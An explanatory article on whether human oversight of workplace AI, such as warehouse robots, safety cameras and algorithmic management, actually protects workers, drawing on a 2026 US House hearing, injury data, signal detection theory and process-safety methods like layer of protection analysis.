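# Human oversight of AI as a safeguard for workers

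## What "human in the loop" means

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does and steps in when it goes wrong. In workplaces, these systems range from robots that move goods to software that sets shifts and scores employees. Employers, regulators and AI vendors often cite this oversight as a reason the system is safe for the people who work around it. Job titles for the role vary, but "overseer" is the clearest general word because "supervisor" at work also means a manager.

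The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control theory, where it means the cycle in which a machine measures something, acts on it and measures again. People now use the phrase for almost any set-up that includes a person, and these set-ups differ a good deal in what the person has to do and can prevent.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, name three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. In *Artificial intelligence in Industry 4.0*, a report for the European Trade Union Institute, Bérastégui (2024) uses these terms and asks what each means for safety at work.

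In a warehouse, one person at a screen might oversee ten mobile robots that carry shelves along aisles where people also walk and pick goods. Each robot's software has to tell a person from a box. Bérastégui recounts a 2023 case in which a robot arm in a warehouse for agricultural products mistook an employee for a box and crushed him to death.

With a human *in the loop*, each robot stops before a risky move, such as entering an occupied aisle, and waits for the overseer's approval. This slows the work. Suppose each robot sends one request every thirty seconds. Ten robots then send twenty a minute, which leaves the overseer three seconds for each. Either the robots queue, or the overseer starts to approve requests without looking at them. Bérastégui warns of this bottleneck and adds that the operator may lack the information or the options to influence every decision. *Data Governance for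 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, which turns into rubber-stamping as the volume of requests grows.

The US National Safety Council's *AI Glossary for Safety & Health Professionals* (2026) is more hopeful. It defines human in the loop as a design in which people "review, approve, or intervene in AI decisions", and credits the design with preventing blind reliance on automation. This is better read as the aim than the effect, because an overseer with three seconds per request can approve every one and still rely blindly on the machine.

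With a human *on the loop*, the robots drive by themselves while the overseer watches all ten and can stop any of them. This avoids delays for human approval but requires the overseer's sustained attention. Bérastégui uses nearly the same example, a single operator in charge of several industrial robots on an assembly line, and points out that keeping track of the system and its surroundings gets harder as the system grows more complex. An operator who trusts the robots too much rarely intervenes, and one who distrusts them intervenes too often. For the National Safety Council, the main difficulty is that workers may have to respond at once without fully understanding how the system behaves.

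How many robots can one person handle? *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, gives a simple formula for the load on a shared operator:

$$\rho_N = N \frac{T_{\rm int}}{T_{\rm auto}}$$

Here *N* is the number of robots, *T*<sub>int</sub> the time a person spends intervening on one robot and *T*<sub>auto</sub> the time that robot runs. In a test with one robot, a handling task with test tubes took 42 seconds of intervention over 1,365 seconds of running. Ten such robots would take up 30.8% of one operator's time, or 8.5% on the lightest of the four tasks. These figures are estimates from single-robot runs, and as averages they don't account for two robots needing help at once. At a load of 30.8%, with alerts arriving at random, the operator would already be busy with another robot for about one alert in four. In a laboratory the waiting robot can pause, but a worker in the path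 of a moving robot can't wait for the operator to become free. The formula also counts only the time spent intervening, while much of the overseer's effort in a warehouse goes into watching.

Some teams divide the job for this reason. In *HELP* (2026), another robot-training project, two people look after twelve robots. A floor operator watches them on site and flags the ones in trouble, while a remote operator's only job is to take over the flagged machines. The purpose is to train robots, not to protect anyone, but the split shows that watching and acting compete for the same person's attention.

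*Human in command* is the broader principle that people decide whether, when and how to use the system. In the warehouse, this means deciding whether robots may enter the aisles while pickers are there, how fast they may drive, and when to withdraw them after a near miss. This doesn't delay individual moves or require anyone to watch a screen, but it does take time away from the floor, because someone with the authority to change the plan has to read the incident records. It also can't stop a robot that is about to hit somebody. Bérastégui treats the two loops as possible means of achieving human command, so an employer may well use them together with it.

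The loops also differ in what happens when the overseer's attention lapses. Robots with an overseer in the loop stand still if that person walks away, while those with an overseer on the loop keep driving. The National Safety Council uses the term "fail-safe design" for a system that defaults to a safe state when something fails. In-the-loop approval has a little of this protection when the overseer is absent, but none when the overseer approves something carelessly.

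The fourth possibility, the human *out of the loop*, can be the safest of the four. Bérastégui gives the example of a driver-assistance system that overrides the driver when it detects an imminent collision, because a person can't react fast enough and a late intervention may do more harm than good.

### What the overseer has to accomplish

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to set out what a human overseer is there to achieve. Its framework came out of a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, which brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. It measures effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood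 and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly describes effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes and being more than a symbolic gesture.

Gaube and colleagues then separate three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before.

- *Handover*: the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A robot meets a collapsed pallet, stops and signals for help. The overseer needs to know enough about the situation to take control safely, but does not have to discover that something is wrong.
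- *Error detection*: the person finds faulty behaviour and decides whether to override it. The robot has classified a crouching picker as a box and is driving on, with no warning on the screen.
- *Synergy*: the person corrects the AI where it is wrong and leaves it alone where it is right, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

The distinction matters when an employer offers evidence that oversight works. An overseer who rescues stalled robots all day has shown skill at handover, but that is little evidence that they would protect the crouching picker. For worker safety, the most useful measure is usually the *catch rate*, the share of AI errors that the overseer corrects or stops before they cause harm.

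Organisations often adopt AI because it promises better decisions than human experts make, and then appoint those same fallible humans to detect its errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) calls this ironic, but also points to cases in which operators did identify the errors of automated systems. A person who is worse than a machine on average can still spot some of its mistakes.

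The framework covers other people besides the one at the screen. An engineer who studies weeks of data and retrains the robots provides what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and an officer who enforces rules and contracts provides compliance oversight. Both may prevent later accidents, but only real-time oversight can prevent one that is about to happen. Most people mean real-time oversight when they say that a human is in the loop.

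For real-time oversight to prevent an injury, the overseer has to get through four steps:

1. *Notice* that something may be wrong.
2. *Judge* correctly that the AI is in error.
3. *Overrule* it, which takes both the authority and a working means of doing so.
4. *Act in time*, before anyone is hurt.

The overseer must notice a problem, judge it, overrule the system and do so in time, and a weakness at any step limits the whole process. These steps correspond fairly closely to the five preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set for monitoring and intervention. Noticing requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer detect it. Judging requires that the overseer interpret it properly. Overruling requires that the overseer be capable of intervening and that the intervention be feasible. Their list doesn't treat time separately, but includes delays in the signal under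 availability and urgency under feasibility. That may be good enough at a hospital desk. Near moving machinery, it is better to treat time as a separate step, because an overseer can see the danger, understand it, have the stop button in hand and still press it half a second too late.

An overseer must also be willing to intervene. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists self-control and fitting intentions among the things an effective overseer needs, along with knowledge of the situation and power over the system. An overseer who expects a reprimand for every stoppage may have the authority to overrule the system but never use it.

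Human oversight can fail even after the person has recognised the problem, as a case in Bérastégui's report shows. In 2024, an AI-powered tram on a test run in Saint Petersburg ran into a crowd of pedestrians. The experienced driver said that the AI system suddenly switched off and that both the brakes and the back-up emergency brake failed, leaving him unable to stop the tram.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and automation bias

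Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an AI error. The overseer scores a *hit* by recognising an error, and a *miss* by letting one pass. A *false alarm* occurs when the AI was right and the overseer treats it as wrong. (When the AI is right and the overseer leaves it alone, the technical name is a correct rejection.)

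Hits and false alarms have to be considered together, because someone who stops every robot at the slightest doubt will score many hits but bring the warehouse to a standstill. A hit also doesn't mean the error gets corrected, since the overseer may recognise it but lack the power or time to act.

The same terms also apply to the AI when its own job is detection, which can cause confusion. If a robot's camera system fails to register a picker, the AI has missed, and an overseer who spots the failure scores a hit. If the robot brakes for an empty carton, the AI has produced a false alarm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that a false alarm may cause only needless braking and a delay, whereas an undetected person on the track can die. Yet earlier experiments often found that false alarms harmed people's performance and their trust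 in the automation more than misses did. Most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks, so the finding may not hold when people can easily see the machine's mistake.

Overseers do not err at random. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to treat its silence as proof that all is well. The formal definition, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes people who use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Two kinds of error follow:

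- A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice. The screen shows "aisle clear", the overseer can see a shadow moving behind the shelf, and approves the move anyway.
- An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. A robot drifts out of its lane, no warning appears, and the overseer does nothing.

The National Safety Council's entry on automation bias focuses mostly on errors of commission, in which people trust wrong outputs and ignore their own observations. Errors of omission are at least as serious a danger for a human on the loop, because the overseer is there to notice what the software fails to flag.

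### Where a watching person ranks among safety measures

Safety professionals had a way of ranking protective measures long before AI came into workplaces. In NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (NIOSH is the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health) the ranking has five levels, in order of general effectiveness. In the warehouse they might look like this:

| Level | What it does | Warehouse example |
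|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Robots and people never share an aisle |
| Substitution | Replaces it with something safer | Lighter, slower robots |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard away from the worker | A fence whose gate cuts the power when it opens |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Training, walking routes, limits on time in the aisles |
| Personal protective equipment | Shields the worker's body | Safety shoes, hard hats |

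NIOSH ranks the top three levels higher because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment need constant effort from employees and supervisors, and they protect workers only as long as that effort lasts.

Having a person watch robots and stop them when necessary is an administrative control. Although the stop button is engineered, the protection depends on somebody noticing the danger and pressing it, while NIOSH's best engineering controls need minimal action from the user. A gate that cuts the power, for example, works just as well when workers are tired at the end of a night shift. Dashboards and alerts can make the overseer's work easier, but the protection still depends on the overseer.

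The ranking is a general rule, and a badly designed fence can protect workers less than an alert colleague does. NIOSH accepts that administrative controls can be effective, and sees a use for them while employers put other measures in place. People can also respond to dangers that designers did not foresee. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as one layer in a larger risk management system and say it cannot address every risk. Oversight becomes a problem when an employer offers it as a substitute for a fence.

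### Whom the overseer protects

Much of the research on overseers concerns oversight that protects people other than workers. Romeo and Conti (2025) frame their review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, around healthcare, law and public administration. Gaube and colleagues use the running example of a radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a head scan. If the check fails, the patient suffers rather than the radiologist. These studies are still useful for worker safety, because noticing a wrong output and resisting a wrong suggestion require the same human abilities in a clinic as in a warehouse. They are a weaker guide to the later steps of the chain, because a radiologist normally has the authority to reject the AI's reading and some time to think about it, while a warehouse overseer may have neither.

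When AI puts workers at risk, the person overseeing it may be a colleague watching a screen or one of those workers, such as a picker whose employer expects her to monitor the robots around her while she fills orders. In *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, the harm may be an exhausting work rate or an unjust dismissal. The overseer is then often a manager who reviews the software's recommendations and answers to the employer, who may have bought the software to raise the work rate.

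## Where human oversight is claimed to protect workers

On February 11, 2026, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on AI and workplace safety. Safety+Health's *House subcommittee hearing explores AI and worker safety* reports that the three witnesses from industry all told Representative Glenn Grothman that human oversight, or "having a human in the loop", is critical. They had to answer questions about this claim. The fourth witness was Doug Parker, who used to run the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules.

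### The House hearing and the Ohio robot

Eric Hoplin (2026), who heads the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors, made the claim most fully. In written testimony, he argues that AI for workplace safety should "always keep human judgment and decision-making 'in the loop'", and that employers and safety professionals "retain full authority". Workers may have less authority. According to Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that summarises congressional hearings, a committee member asked whether employees could override these systems, and Hoplin indicated that they could override certain features, depending on the design.

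The only safety results in the written testimony came from Samsara, which sells AI cameras and sensors for vehicles and job sites. In *The Impact of Technology and AI on Workplace Safety*, Samsara executive Johan Land (2026) reports that fleets with its technology had 37% fewer crashes within six months and a 96% fall in phone use at the wheel. These are the company's own totals, and Land describes no comparison group. Even if the cameras caused the whole improvement, the figures don't measure how often a person corrected a wrong alert. Neither Hoplin nor the third industry witness, Jeff Buczkiewicz (2026) of the Mason Contractors Association of America, offered figures on that.

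Grothman also asked for examples of harm from too little human supervision of AI. Land knew of none in his own experience, and Buczkiewicz couldn't name a case, though he expected errors without oversight. Parker described a robot crushing a manufacturing worker against a wall in Ohio. Safety+Health attributes the accident to a failure to reprogram the robot after maintenance, and doesn't mention whether the worker survived. Nimitz Tech describes the accident as fatal and adds that someone had moved the robot. Neither gives the employer or the date, and Parker left the case out of his written testimony, so the report of a death comes only from Nimitz Tech's newsletter summary.

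"That's an example of humans being in charge but also complacent," Parker said. Grothman had asked what goes wrong when people are missing, but Parker's example was a machine for which people were responsible. Neither account mentions AI, and a robot that needs reprogramming after someone moves it was probably following fixed instructions. The people responsible failed to complete a step before switching it back on, which is different from missing a subtle error in its output. The case counts against the view that a human presence is enough, but it is little evidence about how well an overseer catches an AI's mistakes.

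Parker (2026), in *Testimony of the Hon. Douglas L. Parker*, supports the principles of the American Society of Safety Professionals, under which safety professionals oversee AI safety tools. But he criticizes employers for skipping steps. Software that monitors whether production-line workers lift correctly may prevent some injuries, but he says the employer should first ask whether the job needs lifting at all, or whether a conveyor could do it. Otherwise, he warns, the technology may create "a system in which hazards are tolerated".

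### Four settings compared

The industry witnesses spoke mostly about cameras and sensors that warn people. Employers also use AI to drive machines, manage staff and run industrial processes, and the overseer's job differs in each. The times in this table are rough and vary from site to site.

| Setting | What the AI decides | How an error can harm a worker | What the overseer should do | Time to act |
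|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that move | Route, speed, whether an object is a person | Collision, crushing | Approve moves, or watch and stop the machine | Often a few seconds or less |
| Cameras, wearables and sensors | Whether to raise an alert | Nobody learns of a hazard, or people stop heeding alerts | Check the alert and deal with the hazard | Seconds for a forklift, hours for heat, days for a worn part |
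| Algorithmic management | Tasks, pace, shifts, ratings, discipline | Exhaustion, skipped breaks, unsafe speed, loss of a job | Review recommendations and targets | Hours to weeks |
| Process control and software agents | Ventilation, reaction conditions, shutdowns, inspection dates | Toxic exposure, machinery accidents, missed repairs | Watch readings, approve or reverse actions | Seconds to hours for a process, days for a schedule |

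### Machines that move

A warehouse robot, self-driving forklift or driverless mining truck has to detect whether an object ahead is a person. The overseer may sit in a control room watching several vehicles on screen, or may be the worker standing next to the machine. Either way, the overseer has little time to react. A truck at 40 km/h travels about 11 metres a second, so if the overseer takes two seconds to notice a problem and press stop, the truck travels about 22 metres before the brakes engage.

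*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 robot-related claims in a state insurance database that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers read each possible case. In about 85% of the confirmed claims, the worker missed no more than a week of work. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 57.9% of the claims, and overexertion and similar strains for another 20.6%. An overseer who watches for AI errors would not prevent some of these injuries, such as a back strain from loading parts into a robot.

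The researchers recorded whether each robot was mobile, caged and switched on, but not whether anyone had the job of overseeing it. Their data therefore can't show how many injuries oversight failed to prevent, or how many it did prevent, since a prevented accident would not have led to a claim. Trying to reach a safety control can itself injure someone, as in one case where a worker reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over his hand.

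For the United States as a whole, Suresh and colleagues cite 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, and 77 incidents with severe injuries between 2015 and 2022. They connect the severe injuries to gaps in guards and collision-avoidance systems, which are engineering controls rather than human oversight.

Hoplin's main example of moving machines relies on engineering as well. In the storage systems he describes, several dozen robots run along a grid and bring bins of stock to people at workstations. He says these systems reduce lifting, walking and foot traffic around forklifts. Workers get those benefits because they are away from the robots, whether or not anyone is watching the machines. Parker, who once worked at the federal mine safety agency, gives the similar example of proximity detection systems, which help keep machinery from striking miners.

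### Cameras, wearables and sensors

In this setting, the AI determines whether a picture or sensor reading shows a hazard that warrants an alert. Hoplin's examples include a camera that can detect near misses between forklifts at a warehouse intersection, and a wearable the size of a key fob that vibrates and beeps when its wearer makes a movement that could injure the spine. The overseer is the manager who gets the alert or the worker who wears the device.

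Hoplin argues that computer vision "is not agentic and cannot act on its own", so it still requires human judgement and action. That is true almost by definition, since an alert does nothing until somebody responds to it. But responding to alerts is different from checking the AI. If the camera misses a picker who has stepped behind a reversing forklift, no alert appears and the manager has nothing to review.

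The harm from a missed alert depends on what the employer changed when it installed the camera. If drivers still check the corner themselves, a missed alert leaves the picker no worse off than before, but if the employer removed the mirror or the person who used to guide the forklift, the picker has lost a protection and may not know it. False alarms do harm more slowly, as people learn to ignore alerts, and they can easily outnumber true alarms where real hazards are rare. The National Safety Council lists both kinds of error among the key risks of computer vision, along with worse performance in poor lighting and complex surroundings.

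The time available also depends on when the overseer checks. Buczkiewicz's association has built an AI system called GEORGE, which checks photographs of building sites, monitors for missing protective gear and calculates how to brace a masonry wall under construction. A contractor enters details such as the wall's height, the wind speed and the age of the grout, and the calculator displays a warning, for example that a 30-foot wall needs external bracing. A badly braced wall can fail in seconds, but the calculator gives its answer before work begins, so a foreman who doubts it has time to look it up in the published bracing standard. If he accepts a wrong answer, he probably won't have time to correct the mistake once the wall starts to move. Buczkiewicz reports that an earlier version handles about 50 dictionaries' worth of user input a month, but gives no error rate for any of its tools.

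Land's proposals to Congress would give this kind of AI a larger role. He suggests that heat rules could rely less on broad temperature assumptions and more on sensors and wearables that identify each worker's risk. This could protect someone who overheats on a mild day, but it could also remove a safeguard, depending on how regulators wrote the rule. A fixed limit stops work at a certain temperature, whatever a wristband reads. If the wristband replaced that limit, a faulty reading could keep a worker in the heat because it looked safe to the overseer.

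### Software that manages people

Parker considers AI that employers adopt for business purposes other than safety "a much greater health and safety challenge" than AI safety tools. His main example is algorithmic management. Workers who fear what the software records about them may skip water and bathroom breaks, or work so fast that they get hurt.

An overseer may find no error in software that harms workers. Suppose a warehouse's software raises a picker's target from 100 items an hour to 115 because the fastest third of the staff already manage it. The calculation is correct, and the software is doing what the employer bought it to do. A manager who reviews its warnings one by one can catch a bathroom break logged as idleness. But if the pace itself is causing injuries, the manager needs the power to lower the target, which is closer to "human in command" than to "human in the loop".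 Parker similarly describes the level of acceptable risk as "fundamentally a policy decision made by humans".

Time is less of a constraint here because a manager may have days before a dismissal takes effect, although the strain of an excessive pace builds up with every shift. Court cases on automated dismissal have already raised the harder question of whether the manager can and will disagree with the software.

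Employers can also use safety cameras to manage workers. Hoplin describes warehouse footage that companies often aggregate and anonymise to find dangerous spots. Land describes coaching individual workers based on what the AI recorded them doing. If an employer used such records for discipline, a false alarm that once meant only a needless beep for the driver could lead to lost pay or dismissal. Parker warns that fear of discipline stops workers from speaking openly about safety, including their own mistakes. An overseer would also lose information, because workers are often the first to know that the AI has made a mistake.

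In their written testimony, the three industry witnesses did not discuss software that sets quotas or shifts. Parker gave no figures for the harms he described. Neither side, then, offered evidence on whether a manager's review makes the pace of work safer.

### Process control and software agents

*You vs. the Robot Factory* (Sadowski, 2025) describes a hypothetical chemical factory in which AI sets the reaction conditions, runs the ventilation, steers vehicles and sends workers instructions by phone. Ventilation software trained in dry California might make errors in humid Florida. Its cameras may not recognise some workers because its training data contained too few people like them, or its chemical sensors may clog. A worker could breathe contaminated air before anything looked wrong on a screen.

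The overseer is supposed to watch the readings and take over when the system malfunctions. Sadowski also describes workers intervening wrongly, by overriding strange behaviour that was reducing a hazard. If the fans suddenly run at full power in an empty corridor, the software may have malfunctioned or detected a leak. An overseer who can't tell which could switch off the fans when they are needed, and a fast leak leaves little time to find out.

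Sadowski suggests that AI may be unnecessary in one part of the factory. If a camera system shuts off hazardous machinery when someone enters a restricted area, a laser curtain or a door with a switch might be safer, since a switch doesn't have to recognise a person.

Software agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human input, can make errors that an overseer has time to correct but may not notice. The National Safety Council gives automated inspection scheduling as one use for these agents, and lists reduced human oversight, unclear accountability and errors that spread quickly across systems as key risks. Suppose an agent misreads a date format and postpones the brake checks on forty forklifts. A manager who approves the weekly schedule would have days to object, but the schedule shows only the checks that will happen, so the manager would have to notice that some are missing.

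According to Nimitz Tech, Hoplin said at the hearing that his industry did not deploy AI that overrode human authority. That is some reassurance that people keep final authority, but the manager with the forty forklifts has final authority too. In 2021, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Future of Work*, from the CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, listed systems that run "without the oversight of a human agent" among the concerns about workplace AI. It also discussed the flight-control software behind two crashes of Boeing 737 Max airliners, both of which had trained pilots at the controls.

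### Work design and software design

Sadowski's factory illustrates a larger proposal he calls "algorithmic hygiene", modeled on industrial hygiene, the discipline that identifies and controls health hazards at work. In his view, software can't create a new collision or chemical hazard by itself because it has no physical substance. But it can change the risk from an existing forklift or chemical, and it can cause stress directly by changing how people work. Safety professionals can therefore use many of their existing methods without understanding the code. For example, they can study the accident records of a self-driving forklift or measure the air in a room where AI controls the ventilation.

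The scheme groups controls for these hazards by who can carry them out. *Work-design controls* belong to the employer. For a self-driving forklift, they include training workers in how it behaves, even if they don't operate it, and telling them how the company will use the forklift's camera footage. *Software-design controls* belong to the developer, often an outside vendor, and include using training and test data that match conditions at the site and providing understandable explanations of the forklift's behaviour.

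Sadowski does not include a person who watches the forklift among his examples of either kind. He discusses the decision to override under "worker–algorithm trust", one of several characteristics of an AI system that may affect hazards. Workers over-trust an algorithm when they fail to halt a harmful action, and under-trust it when they take over even though it was right. In this scheme, human oversight may create danger as well as reduce it.

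An overseer needs both kinds of control. The employer decides how many forklifts one person watches, for how long, and whether she can stop one without being reprimanded. The developer decides what her screen shows and what the forklift does if the connection drops. Hoplin says his members typically deploy AI that other companies developed. They can promise to keep a person in the loop, but they depend on a vendor for much of what that person can see and do.

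The scheme in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) has modest evidence behind it. It came from an informal literature review and conversations with researchers and practitioners, and Sadowski and Howard present it as a starting point for field work. NIOSH funded the article, which does not necessarily represent the institute's official position.

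The CDC published five options for managing AI risks at work in 2024, and these also leave out real-time oversight: new skills for safety staff, joint evaluations with developers, independent audits, certification, and methods for building up evidence that a system is safe. Most of this work happens before the system is in use. The same document also includes a good reason to monitor the system afterwards, which is that some design risks may not appear until an employer starts using it.

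### Claims and warnings from safety bodies

The National Safety Council makes the most confident claim, that a human in the loop "prevents blind reliance on automation", but it cites no study or figure in support. The council also gives a reason to doubt this in its entry on reliability, where it says that AI that works well in testing but fails in practice "can create false confidence".

In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, warned that over-reliance on automation and AI can decrease critical human judgement, which may increase the danger when systems fail, according to UN News' *AI lightens the workload*. Human oversight could therefore protect workers at first but become less effective as the overseer comes to trust the system. For example, a new overseer may question every alert in the first week but hardly look at them after six months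 without a mistake. UN News reports no measurements of how large this effect is or how soon it begins.

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that employers use to manage staff. *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, stresses that the Act adds to existing EU and national law. Complying with the Act alone does not guarantee that an employer is using the technology lawfully. An employer who appoints an overseer to satisfy the Act still has the older duties to assess and prevent risks. These legal requirements leave open how well the overseer will perform.

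The most detailed advice for employers is in a Canadian guide, the Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), which makes recommendations for seven stages in the life of an AI system, from choosing its purpose to retiring it. At the start, the employer should ask whether the system will make the pace of work unmanageable. Before the launch, testers should check how it performs on safety-critical tasks, such as alerting a worker to a hazard. Afterwards, safety professionals, managers or an AI oversight committee should watch for declining performance and search incident reports for accidents to which the AI contributed.

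A committee of this kind is closer to human in command than to real-time oversight. It could question a work target that a manager reviewing individual cases would have to accept. The Institute for Work & Health drew its recommendations from existing literature and describes the framework as preliminary. Jared Bierbrier, who co-wrote it, notes that it uses a broad definition of AI and that recommendations for specific systems are still needed.

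## How much protection an overseer adds

Multiplying an overseer's chances of success at each of the four steps gives an estimate of how much protection oversight adds. If dangerous AI errors occur at a rate *f*, the rate that reaches workers is

$$f \times (1 - p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)$$

The catch rate is the product of four chances: that the overseer notices the error (*p*<sub>1</sub>), judges it correctly (*p*<sub>2</sub>), is able to overrule the system (*p*<sub>3</sub>), and acts before anyone is hurt (*p*<sub>4</sub>).

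### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse's robots make 20 errors a year that would injure someone if nobody stepped in. Suppose also, for illustration, that the overseer notices 90% of them, judges 80% of those correctly, can overrule the robot in 95% of the correctly judged cases, and acts in time in 90% of those. Each step succeeds at least 80% of the time, but together they stop only about 62% of the errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9), so about 8 of the 20 would still injure someone. To stop 90% of the errors with four equally reliable steps, the overseer would have to succeed at each one more than 97% of the time.

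The weakest step offers the most room for improvement. If better training raised the rate of correct judgement from 80% to 90%, the catch rate would rise to 69%, while a stop button that always worked would raise it only to 65%. But if the overseer cannot stop the robot, the catch rate is zero no matter how carefully they watch.

Each chance in the formula covers only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of a robot's errors are glaring and half are invisible, and the overseer can notice and correctly judge only the glaring ones. The overseer then notices and correctly judges 50% of all errors. Multiplying the share of all errors noticed (50%) by the share of all errors the overseer could judge correctly (50%) would wrongly give 25%. An employer who tests noticing and judging separately, on different sets of errors, can easily make this mistake.

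The rate *f* can also change once somebody is watching. The employer might let the robots drive faster because there is now an overseer. If dangerous errors then rise from 20 a year to 52, an overseer who catches 62% of them still misses about 20, so the workers are no safer than before.

### What process safety credits to an operator

Chemical plants and refineries have long relied on people to answer alarms, and their engineers estimate how much protection this adds with a standard method called *layer of protection analysis*, or LOPA. It multiplies how often something goes wrong, such as a valve sticking open, by the chance that each safeguard fails. A safeguard counts as a *protection layer* if it can stop the accident by itself, independently of what started it. Its *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it does not work when it is needed.

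Analysts usually assume that a trained operator responding to an alarm has a 0.1 probability of failure. At that rate, 2 of the 20 dangerous errors would get through, compared with about 8 for the illustrative overseer. *Plug holes in Swiss cheese model* (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2017) applies this figure to simple, well-documented actions with clear and reliable signs that the operator needs to act. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) estimates that the lowest achievable probability is about 0.05, which analysts would normally round up to 0.1. These figures are based partly on estimates from nuclear control rooms, where several operators are available to respond. Bridges and Clark note that many chemical plants have fewer people on hand. A warehouse with one person watching ten robots is even less like a nuclear control room.

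Companies don't all use 0.1. Stauffer's *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)* reports on a consultancy's survey of more than 200 safety practitioners. It found that 43% typically credit an operator's response with cutting risk tenfold, which is the same as 0.1, while about 35% allow less than that and 10% allow nothing. Some companies allow a hundredfold reduction, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013). In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, requires a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction to meet the engineering standard for automatic safety systems.

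Even the ordinary credit has conditions, and *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes how a plant can meet them. The operator needs an unambiguous cue and a troubleshooting guide for the specific alarm. A response that involves diagnosing a novel fault gets no credit under LOPA. That rule would exclude much AI oversight. For example, when a robot mistakes a crouching picker for a box, no alarm sounds, and the overseer may never have seen that error before.

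The operator must also have time to detect the problem, work out what to do and finish doing it before the point of no return. Bridges and colleagues call for more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. An overseer with two seconds to stop a robot would fall far short of this, but a manager with a week to review an inspection schedule might have enough time.

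Operators also need practice, including the backups who cover for sickness and holidays. Bridges and colleagues estimate its effect by multiplying a baseline error rate of 0.0008 by a practice factor

$$PF = \left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2$$

where *n* is the number of times a year that the operator answers this alarm, in drills or for real. With one practice a year and good conditions in every other respect, the chance of failure comes to about 0.022. They then multiply by penalties for poor conditions. A boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes carries a penalty of five, which raises the figure to 0.11. Slight fatigue, which they consider normal in the industry, doubles it to 0.22. Above 0.1 they allow no credit at all. The multipliers are rough, but watching robots that rarely go wrong is close to the boring task they describe,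 and an overseer who does it for a whole shift could lose the credit on that ground alone.

Finally, the plant has to test its operators and audit the results. Bridges and colleagues reject the common belief that a written procedure and a training programme are enough to justify 0.1.

### Independence from the AI

Independence is the condition that causes the most trouble for AI oversight. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report written after an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, applies it to alarms on petrol tanks. If an accident starts because a tank's gauge fails, the company can't claim any protection from an alarm that relies on the same gauge.

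The explosion at Buncefield shows why. On the night of December 10, 2005, a tank there was filling with petrol. Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* describes the tank's two safeguards, a gauge that let employees monitor the level and a separate switch meant to shut off the flow automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch didn't work. *Accimap Buncefield*, a diagram of the accident's causes, shows that the alarms were effectively disabled too, because they used the gauge's signal. The gauge had stuck so often that staff used alarm clocks to time the filling. The tank overflowed and the petrol vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, though HSE's *Buncefield response* records no deaths. Watching the screen more closely would not have helped the operators, because the screen gave no sign that the tank was still filling.

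An overseer who sees only what the AI displays is in the same position. Suppose the overseer's screen shows a map of the objects that the robots have recognised. If a robot's software mistakes a picker for a box, the map shows a box, and the overseer has no reason to object. This overseer might notice 90% of all errors, such as robots stalling or taking strange routes, but almost none of the errors that endanger pickers. The *p*<sub>1</sub> in the formula has to be estimated from the dangerous errors, because an average over all errors can be far too high.

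Live video would help, since the overseer could recognise the picker without the software. But if the video comes from the robot's own camera, a dirty lens can still prevent both the overseer and the software from recognising the picker. A separate camera on the ceiling, or a window onto the floor, removes that shared weakness.

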